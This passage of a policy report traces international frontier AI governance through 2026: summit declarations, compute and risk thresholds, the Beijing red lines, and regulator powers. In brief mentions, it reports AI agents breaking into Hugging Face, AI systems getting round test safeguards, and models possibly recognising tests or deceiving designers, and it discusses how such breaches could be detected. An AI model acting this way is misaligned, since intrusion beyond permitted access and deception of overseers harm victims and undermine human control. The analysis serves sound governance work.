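- **The leaders' declaration** has the signatures of ten countries and the EU. The leaders agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The UK government announced that the institutes would share what they learn about models' capabilities and limits, and would monitor "AI harms and safety incidents".
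- **The ministerial statement** has 28 signatories, counting the EU. UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists them. The ministers agreed that a frontier model could pose "severe risks" if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. They also promised to work on thresholds for such risks.
- **The Frontier AI Safety Commitments** gave sixteen companies, among them the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, until the next summit to publish their safety frameworks. The companies also said that they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits in that framework.

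The company text contains the strongest promise of the three because it states a condition under which a developer would stop. Its weakness is that the developers wrote the limits themselves. The governments' texts are less demanding, but the ministers described a specific ability that would make a model dangerous, which the general guidelines had not done.

China, one of the two countries that build most frontier models, did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, six months after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists just 11 signatories for Seoul, mostly Western, but that figure covers only the leaders' declaration. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia also signed the ministerial statement, so support fell less between the two summits than the figure of 11 suggests.

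### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how little attention the summit gave to safety, the original subject. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. A discussion of the first Safety Report took place in a back room. The companies' safety frameworks were due at this summit under the Seoul commitments, but the people who wanted to present them had to organise their own events in hotels around the city.

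By the close of the summit, 61 countries had signed its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. Their promises included making AI more widely accessible. The language on risk had become mild. In the copy published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories said they would "keep addressing" the risks of AI to information integrity and "continue the work" on transparency. China signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

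The United States and Britain had different reasons for refusing to sign. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. The British government complained that the statement offered too little on security. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) explained that the government agreed with much of the statement and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, but thought the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. Critics attacked both countries for not signing. Their refusal also left the statement without the support of the United States, which had the most advanced AI companies, and Britain, which had started the summits.

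A second RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, called the summit a setback for managing AI risk around the world, made worse by its timing. Developers were themselves warning about accidents and misuse, and OpenAI had just announced a $500 billion data centre project and the Bank of China a $137 billion fund.

The French approach has some merit. CSIS calls the Paris statement the most inclusive of the series, and most of the 61 signatories have no frontier developer to regulate. They have good reason to care more about whether their citizens can use AI than about how an American company tests it. But a text for 61 countries can include only what all of them want. Support grew as the language on severe risk got weaker, and the next summit continued both trends.

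Delegations from more than 80 countries met in New Delhi in February 2026. Their declaration had seven "chakras", or pillars, including safe and trustworthy AI and giving more countries access to AI resources. The United States and China both endorsed the text, which relied on voluntary cooperation. Developers made new commitments to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, which are useful but unlikely to stop a dangerous model. CeSIA, the French group that had co-organised the call for red lines, headlined its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). The campaign had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines in New Delhi, but they did not.

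### The G7 at Évian

Governments turned their attention back to severe risk within four months, mainly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It could help defenders repair their systems or attackers break into them. John Kirton, who studies the G7 at the University of Toronto, wrote in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) that the model had shocked every G7 leader by exposing the weakness of their military, government and commercial networks. A few days before their June summit, President Donald Trump shocked them again by cutting off foreigners' access to the best American models.

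G7 leaders met in the French resort of Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June and had lunch with the heads of leading AI companies. Kirton counts the lunch as only the second formal summit session that G7 leaders have held with business executives. In a joint statement, the leaders promised to coordinate more closely and to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). These promises placed no conditions on the companies that build the models.

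Access was the more urgent topic. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that European leaders asked the United States to share its latest models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that this would benefit both sides because their financial systems are connected. The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use restricted models to strengthen their defences. Macron called for international regulation, but the reason quoted in Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* is the need to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes and dangerous individuals. An agreement to restrict access in this way would not address the danger of a model that its own developer cannot control.

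G7 members have mostly complied with their AI commitments, as far as anyone has measured. Kirton puts their compliance at 74% for AI commitments from the 2018 and 2025 summits, and at 91% for the broader set of digital commitments from 2025. However, modest promises are easier to keep, and a government can keep a promise to assess something without changing what any company does.

In July all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing by Brookings, another Washington think tank, cited that meeting, together with Évian, as evidence that the United States and China were moving further apart. Two weeks after the Geneva meeting, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

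### The Call for Control

AI was one of the main subjects when leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly in September. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributed this to incidents in which people had lost control of AI and to warnings from company insiders. On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a one-page appeal, which appears on the website of Finland's president as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The list of names begins with Norway's prime minister and Finland's president and includes the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

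These leaders cite recent cases of AI systems getting round the safeguards on tests and breaking into real systems. No earlier declaration had been able to point to such events, and the Bletchley signatories had written only about what might happen. The leaders make three requests, each to a different audience:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
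- Governments and regional organisations should "further develop and coordinate" common standards, and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution.

The wording is strongest at the start, where the leaders asked for "mandatory" testing, but they addressed that request to companies. The leaders who signed could make testing mandatory themselves, and they did not promise to do so. They used the weakest verb for their most ambitious idea, the new institution, and set no date for any of the three requests.

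Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States and China had not signed. It rightly added that a missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition. But without the United States and China, the leaders were mostly asking companies based in other countries to act responsibly.

### The White House Accord

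Eight days later, on 29 September, companies signed the American government's own text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. The title is misleading to readers of the campaigners' statement against superintelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, and an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to do the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

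The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. This order is odd, because the auditors should be in place a month before the standards are due. They may spend that month arranging contracts and access. It would be a bad sign if a company announced in early January that its audit was complete.

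These deadlines are the nearest of any in this group of texts, and anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor is independent or sees anything important. The promises are voluntary, so the companies can also withdraw. But the companies made them to a president who had cut off a developer's foreign users in June, so they may be more reluctant to break these promises than one would expect of voluntary ones.

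### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. They agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the first text in this series that both governments and companies signed. At Seoul, governments and companies had signed separate documents, so that neither was responsible for the other's promises.

The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All but France had already signed the Call for Control. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine. The companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs,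 Domyn and Synthesia are on both lists, while the Japanese developer Sakana AI is only on the Canadian one. Four civil society organisations supported the declaration on the first day, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and AI Safety Connect, one of the groups behind September's statement on recursive self-improvement.

Even the wording differs slightly between versions. In the Canadian copy, the participants see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification to that list. Verification is the part of the experts' programme that states have been slowest to accept, so its inclusion is welcome, but none of the detailed commitments that follow is about how to do it.

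Those commitments vary a great deal in strength, as a comparison with the Call for Control shows.

| Subject | Call for Control (September) | Paris Call (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Companies should make it part of "mandatory" protocols | Developers will "support" it "where appropriate" |
| Serious incidents | Governments should share reports | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting |
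| Shutting a model down | Not mentioned | Developers "commit" to fail-safe mechanisms |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments "commit" to offer confidential channels |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Not mentioned | Governments "recognize the need" to clarify it |
| New international body | UN members should "explore creating" one | Signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

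The most substantial promise is that developers will be able to restrict, pause or shut down a model, including one in training or used only by their own staff. The July break-in began in that kind of setting, and Hugging Face signed the same document as the company whose agents had attacked it. The promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it does not cover copies that other people have downloaded. Several signatories publish their models' weights, and on this point they only "acknowledge the risk" that someone will remove the safeguards.

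Other commitments are weaker than they sound. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Companies must obey the law anyway, so this promise adds something only where an authority recognises a standard without requiring it. The sentence on independent evaluation uses the word "appropriate" twice and refers to "existing practices and arrangements", which a developer could read as permission to carry on as before. One heading commits all the signatories to share information about incidents, but in the detailed text they only recognise the value of doing so.

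In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), Ana-Maria Stanciuc reported the main objection to the declaration, which is CeSIA's view that it lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also noted that the signatories set no common limits on risk. Macron, however, announced that he had obtained commitments from everyone present on independent evaluation, warnings about serious incidents, and the responsibility of developers. He did not say what would happen to a signatory that broke a commitment, so his announcement does not really answer CeSIA's objection.

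CeSIA's criticism is factually correct, since the declaration sets no penalties or deadlines and provides for no inspectors. Whether that makes it a failure depends on the alternative. Bengio also wants binding rules, yet LawZero supported the declaration, presumably because a promise to build shutdown mechanisms is worth having while there are no such rules. The commitment to publish evaluation results in a standard format could matter more in the long run than its dull wording suggests. If companies keep it, outsiders will be able to compare developers' test results and see which companies publish nothing.

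The absence of major signatories is a more serious problem than the lack of penalties. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Google and Meta had accepted obligations under the White House Accord, so they are evidently willing to promise Washington some things that they would not promise in Paris, or at least not yet. Anthropic and OpenAI joined both. No 2026 text covers all the leading American developers and a Chinese one, which even the Seoul commitments did to a limited extent.

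The coalition of governments changes from one text to the next. The table shows where eight countries stand on five declarations, using the launch list for the Call for Control and the Dutch list of 10 November for the Paris Call. Both calls remain open to new signatures.

| Country | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
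|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of this is probably diplomatic vanity and haste. France stayed out of a Nordic initiative in September, then launched its own seven weeks later and praised the Nordic one in it. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, were not on the Paris list by 10 November, though it is hard to see what they would object to in it. The American and Chinese absences are different because both countries have stayed out of two declarations on frontier risk in two months.

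Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China are both G20 members.

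## Setting risk thresholds and red lines

Governments did not specify in any of these declarations when a developer must add safeguards or stop work. Lawmakers, companies and scientists have tried to do so with four kinds of limit.

| Limit | What it measures | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Calculations used to train the model | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify a regulator, test more closely |
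| Capability threshold | What the model is able to do | Real help for a novice making a biological weapon | Add safeguards, or pause until they are ready |
| Risk threshold | How likely and how severe a harm is | A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year | Reduce the risk or withhold the model |
| Red line | Something no system may do or be used for | Copying itself without permission | Stop, whatever the safeguards or benefits |

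The limits that are easiest to apply early are the least informative about harm. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, because it has to reserve the chips. It can learn what the model can do only by testing it. To estimate the risk, it also has to guess who might misuse the model and how well the safeguards will hold.

Capability thresholds and red lines can apply to the same ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen. A capability threshold allows a developer to release a model with that ability once filters reliably block such help, but a red line forbids release however reliable the filters are.

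### Counting calculations

For a common type of large language model, guidelines from the European Commission (2025) contain this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. The 6 is there because, for each token, the network performs about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the weights should change.

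Take a model with 400 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

A model trained with slightly more than 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations has extra duties under EU law, where the threshold is 10²⁵, but none under California law, where the threshold is 10²⁶.

An inspector who doubts the developer's figures can estimate the total computation from the chips instead. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes it runs at half that speed. At that rate, 20,000 chips would need about six weeks to train the model above and nearly 17 weeks to reach California's threshold. Neither method helps with a training run that nobody has declared.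 The Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* examines this problem.

None of these thresholds is a ban. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations counts as having "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

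The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) mostly requires developers to publish information. Every developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute threshold. Its amended form takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

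The EU also counts computation differently from California and New York. It includes the computation a developer spends on generating private training data, even for samples the developer discards. California and New York list the original training run and later modifications, but do not mention generated data. The EU also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold.

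### What the count misses

Compute was a reasonable stand-in for ability when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger, but it becomes a worse one as they find other ways to improve them. If better algorithms or cleaner data let a developer reach the same ability with a quarter of the compute, the example model's successor needs only 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU would not presume that the successor is risky, even though it is as capable as the original.

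Computation done while a model is in use doesn't count toward its training total. The example model performs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for every token it writes. If it works through a million tokens before answering, instead of a thousand, it does a thousand times as much computation and may solve a much harder problem, but its training total stays at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, is a bigger gap. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a parent model with a trillion weights. The parent then generates a trillion tokens of training text, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a student model with 30 billion weights on that text takes another 1.8 × 10²³. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the operations used to generate the text and train the student, but not those used to train the parent.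 The student's total is about 2.2 × 10²⁴, roughly a fifth of the EU threshold, although it has gained some of the abilities of a model trained with 20 times the threshold.

An earlier New York State Senate bill addressed this by treating any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. The amended act has no such clause. The EU can still use its power to designate a distilled model, but only if officials notice the model.

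Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by modifying someone else's model. In the EU, a company that fine-tunes an existing model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the example model, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone could download such a model and train away its refusals with a tiny fraction of that compute.

A fixed compute threshold also covers too many models as chips get cheaper, because models that were at the frontier three years ago become ordinary. The Commission must adjust its figure when technology requires, and California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definition. The department must favour definitions that outsiders can check and that a developer can apply before training begins. Compute thresholds have both advantages, so they are a good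 way to choose which models to examine, but they are a poor way to decide which models are safe.

### What experts thought in 2024

Most experts held the same view by the autumn of 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a joint study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University. The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October, and an open consultation that had begun in July drew another 45 people.

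The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (average score 1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest could affect the thresholds (1.54). They firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), even as a temporary arrangement until governments take over (−1.03). They did not want governments to set them alone either (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people at risk.

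Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines all scored above 1. Compute thresholds scored 0.28, and the experts disagreed about them more than about any other statement, but they broadly agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

The sharpest split was between people in companies and everyone else. Company respondents leaned against regulators using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). Company respondents were also less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5, compared with 1.33). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so these differences depend on a few dozen people at most. They still fit the pattern regulators would expect, with companies less keen on steps that involve outsiders.

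Most experts wanted the developer to pause if a model crossed a red line (1.27). They were less sure about pausing when a model reached a capability threshold, even if the developer had no adequate safeguards (0.83).

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and some participants volunteered doubts. The participants also answered before California's law and the break-ins of July 2026. Since then, companies have continued to write most of the capability thresholds themselves, the arrangement the experts liked least.

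### The Seoul promise and the companies' thresholds

Ministers at Seoul accepted a role in identifying thresholds for severe risks, according to *AI risk thresholds* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. CFG wanted the Paris summit of February 2025 to follow this with interim limits. Countries would begin by naming a few dangerous abilities, such as an AI being able to help make biological agents, replicate itself or rewrite its own code, and would replace these descriptions with numbers as evidence came in. CFG pointed out that experts in radiology and food safety had set provisional limits by consensus when data were scarce.

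Neither the Paris summit nor the declarations of 2026 set a threshold. The closest is still the Seoul ministers' sentence on models that could help with chemical and biological weapons. The ministers never specified how much help is "meaningful", or what a developer should do when its model can provide it.

In their Seoul commitments, the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The best-known results are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In all three, the company lists dangerous abilities, describes one or more levels of each, tests its models for them, and attaches safeguards to each level. Some levels also carry a promise to stop. For instance, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, if an OpenAI model reaches the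 "critical" level in cyberattack, the company must, under its framework, "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

Each company rates risk on its own scale, so the results are hard to compare. In 2025, Anthropic rated the biological risk from its newest models as medium, while OpenAI rated the risk from its own models as high. Readers cannot tell from these ratings whether OpenAI's models were more dangerous or its staff were just more cautious.

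The companies have also changed their thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities it tracks and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that stopping would achieve little while others carried on.

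Some revision is healthy, because early thresholds were guesses and tests improve. But the company that decides whether a threshold was badly drawn would lose money by respecting it. Anthropic's argument is also an admission that voluntary limits are weakest when competition is strongest, which is when people would most want them to hold.

State laws have changed this only slightly. California requires a large developer to have thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but lets the developer define them. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. These rules make it harder for companies to weaken their commitments unnoticed. They also give lawyers a reason to keep thresholds vague,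 since precise and demanding thresholds expose a company to legal risk that competitors with vaguer ones avoid.

### How much risk is tolerable

A company that sets a capability threshold should be able to explain why it chose that ability and not a lesser one. The natural answer is that the chance of serious harm is too high beyond that point, which implies a numerical limit on that chance. None of the laws or declarations described so far contains such a limit.

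California's law sets numerical thresholds for the severity of a catastrophic risk but not for its likelihood. The risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. For likelihood, the law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", which one developer could in good faith take to mean a chance of one in 100 and another a chance of one in 10,000.

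Suppose a regulator filled the gap by allowing each developer a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. With ten developers whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00001, or one in 100,000

A combined risk of one in 100,000 a year across all developers adds up to about one in 10,000 over a decade. If the limit applied to each model, and every developer released five a year, these figures would be five times higher. The combined risk would be lower if the developers' failures tended to coincide. Whether one in 100,000 a year is acceptable depends on the size of the catastrophe. For an event that killed all eight billion people alive, that risk would be equivalent to an average of 80,000 deaths a year.

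A regulator should set a total for the whole industry before dividing it up. Aviation regulators did this. Historically, there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allotted a hundredth of the total to each, which produced the well-known standard of one in a billion per flight hour for each.

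The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals on the risks people already live with. Under the goals, adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. In both industries, a public authority chose the figure and published its reasoning, and manufacturers and operators had to work with that figure.

AI regulators can copy the procedure more easily than the numbers, because aircraft engineers had decades of crashes to count and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Some experts put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction near zero, while many of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed put it at 10% or more. Spread over a century, 10% is about one in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the total for the ten developers above. When estimates differ this much, whoever makes the estimate effectively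 decides whether the model passes.

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold (average score 1.44) and that reliable methods for estimating risks do not exist (1.23). Their average score was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

They were more positive about an approach from other safety-critical industries that sets two numerical thresholds. A risk above the higher threshold is unacceptable, and a risk below the lower one requires no further action. Between the two, the developer must keep reducing the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This approach depends less on precise estimates, because a developer anywhere in the wide middle band has to keep working to reduce the risk.

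Engineers can estimate how likely a harm is, but they have no special authority on how much risk other people should accept. Elected governments should set that limit, after hearing from the sort of panel the experts favoured. A country that tolerates a high chance of a global catastrophe also imposes that chance on people in other countries, who have no vote in the decision. For now, the limit would be best used to help regulators decide where to set capability thresholds. It is too early to use it to pass or fail individual models.

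### The five Beijing red lines

Red lines avoid the argument about probability, but someone still has to detect when a system crosses one. The five that IDAIS scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024 vary widely in how easy that is to do.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What might reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create an equally able system, without explicit human approval and assistance | Unexplained file transfers or computing jobs |
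| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence "unduly" | Logs of access or resources that its task did not need |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Trials that compare people with and without the model |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Tests on isolated networks, or a real intrusion that investigators trace to a model |
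| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines | Only attempts that fail |

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has since asked for red lines that are clear, verifiable, operational and backed by robust enforcement. The Beijing lines have no enforcement behind them. They do better on the other three criteria, though unevenly.

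Self-copying comes closest to meeting them. At two bytes per weight, the example model would fill about 800 gigabytes, and a developer that watches its network should notice that much data leaving. Self-improvement is much less clear, because engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments for the next model. If a manager approves a research plan and AI agents work on it for a month, it is debatable whether a human gave "explicit" approval to the result. Campaigners want a separate threshold that would trigger a slowdown in this kind of research.

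Victims of a cyberattack can count their losses, even if it takes time to find out who or what was responsible. But the red line forbids an ability, and the strongest models of December 2026 can already attack networks without human direction, so on a literal reading they have probably crossed it. One could object that the losses must be "serious", and the Beijing scientists did not say how large that is. No government had adopted the line, so the break-ins of July 2026 triggered no agreed response under it. In a declaration from the group's fifth meeting, the scientists warned that societies remain unprepared for AI-enabled cyberattacks and that biological misuse is not far behind, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

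For weapons, researchers can give one group of people the model and another only ordinary sources, then compare how well the groups do on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. To apply the red line, someone would have to decide how large a difference to allow, because "substantially" doesn't specify a limit.

A red line against power seeking would not be clear enough. For example, an agent that opens a second cloud account to finish a job on time has gained resources, but two inspectors reading the same log would disagree about whether this was initiative or a breach.

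The red line against deception is the hardest to verify. When a system succeeds in misleading its designers, they do not know it has happened, so inspectors can catch only the clumsy cases. Deception also undermines the other red lines, because much of the evidence about a model's abilities comes from tests that the model may recognise.

The Beijing scientists knew their red lines were unfinished, so they asked for methods to put them into practice before there was a meaningful risk of a breach. For cyberattacks, models that posed such a risk appeared before the methods had been developed. The scientists also wanted the burden of proof to fall on developers.

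Several of the examples on the Global Call's website are easier to check because they restrict what people do with a system. One would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Outsiders can see whether a system has been publicly released, but not what it is able to do. A ban on release would not have covered the July break-ins, because those agents were still inside a company's tests. Another example would forbid developing any system that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it. An inspector could check that by asking the developer for a shutdown drill. No developer that publishes its model's weights could pass, but Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, signed the call.

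Limits on how AI is used have got furthest in law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments that came into force in July 2026 added new categories of banned use to the EU's AI Act. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The two governments could agree on that fairly easily because neither wanted to give AI that control, but no outsider can inspect a nuclear command system to check that they have kept their word.

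People who design red lines tend to put ease of agreement ahead of ease of checking. The World Economic Forum (2025) proposed that a red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and universal. These properties would help diplomats reach agreement, but a line could have all three and still be impossible to monitor. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which drew on 76 experts, did consider measurement, along with unclear definitions and political feasibility.

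The campaign's organisers report that the same six concerns came up at all their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This agreement is useful, but negotiators also need a rule for each concern that an inspector could apply, and by December 2026 they did not have one. That would have made the campaign's end-of-year deadline hard to meet even without the political obstacles. Self-copying would be a sensible place to start because it needs the least interpretation and leaves physical traces.

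## Building an authority that can oversee and enforce

A red line against AI systems copying themselves can't be enforced unless somebody can inspect a developer's network, interpret the logs and order the developer to stop. Bengio and colleagues want national institutions to oversee AI in this way, as public agencies already do for medicines, banks and nuclear power. Governments have started to build these institutions, but progress is uneven. Britain's AI institute is funded but has no legal powers. The EU's AI Office has legal powers but few staff, and the American centre has little funding or legal power.

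### What each power is for

The expert statements ask for a fairly consistent set of powers, though only the *Science* paper includes nearly all of them.

| What the authority needs | What it is for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Checking what developers claim | Officials have to take the company's word |
| Register of frontier models | Knowing which models exist, who built them and from what data | Officials hear of a model when the public does, or never if it stays in-house |
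| Register of large computing clusters | Noticing a training run that nobody declared | The model register contains only honest developers |
| Access to documents and models | Looking for dangerous abilities before release | Officials see only the results a company chose to publish |
| Whistleblower protection | Learning what the documents leave out | Staff who notice a problem keep quiet to protect their jobs |
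| Fines | Making it dearer to break a rule than to follow it | Companies can treat the rules as advice |
| Licensing | Deciding before someone builds or releases a model | The authority can act only after harm |
| Power to stop | Ending a danger quickly | A dangerous model keeps running while lawyers argue |

These powers depend on one another. A regulator needs engineers to tell when a document is misleading, and the engineers need access to have anything to examine. The model register also has to be kept up to date. Bengio and colleagues want it to cover a system and its data sets throughout their life cycle, because developers keep training models and adding tools to them after launch.

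In October 2023 US President Joe Biden ordered companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies would not have had to report a cluster a fifth of that size, though it could pass the EU's training threshold within weeks. A useful register of clusters would need a lower limit than Biden's, and probably some checks on who rents the chips.

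Whistleblower protection costs little and is more urgent than it looks, because ordinary laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. The employees who wrote the "right to warn" letter in 2024 complained that many of the risks that worried them came from legal activities. California's SB 53 partly fixes this by protecting staff who report a developer's activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds the same problem has to rely on older laws.

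*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has launched a confidential whistleblower tool for technology workers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes separate channels for complaints from the public and from businesses that build on someone else's model. It also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. A whistleblower, or a regulator with staff inside the company, might have told the EU sooner.

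### Money and staff

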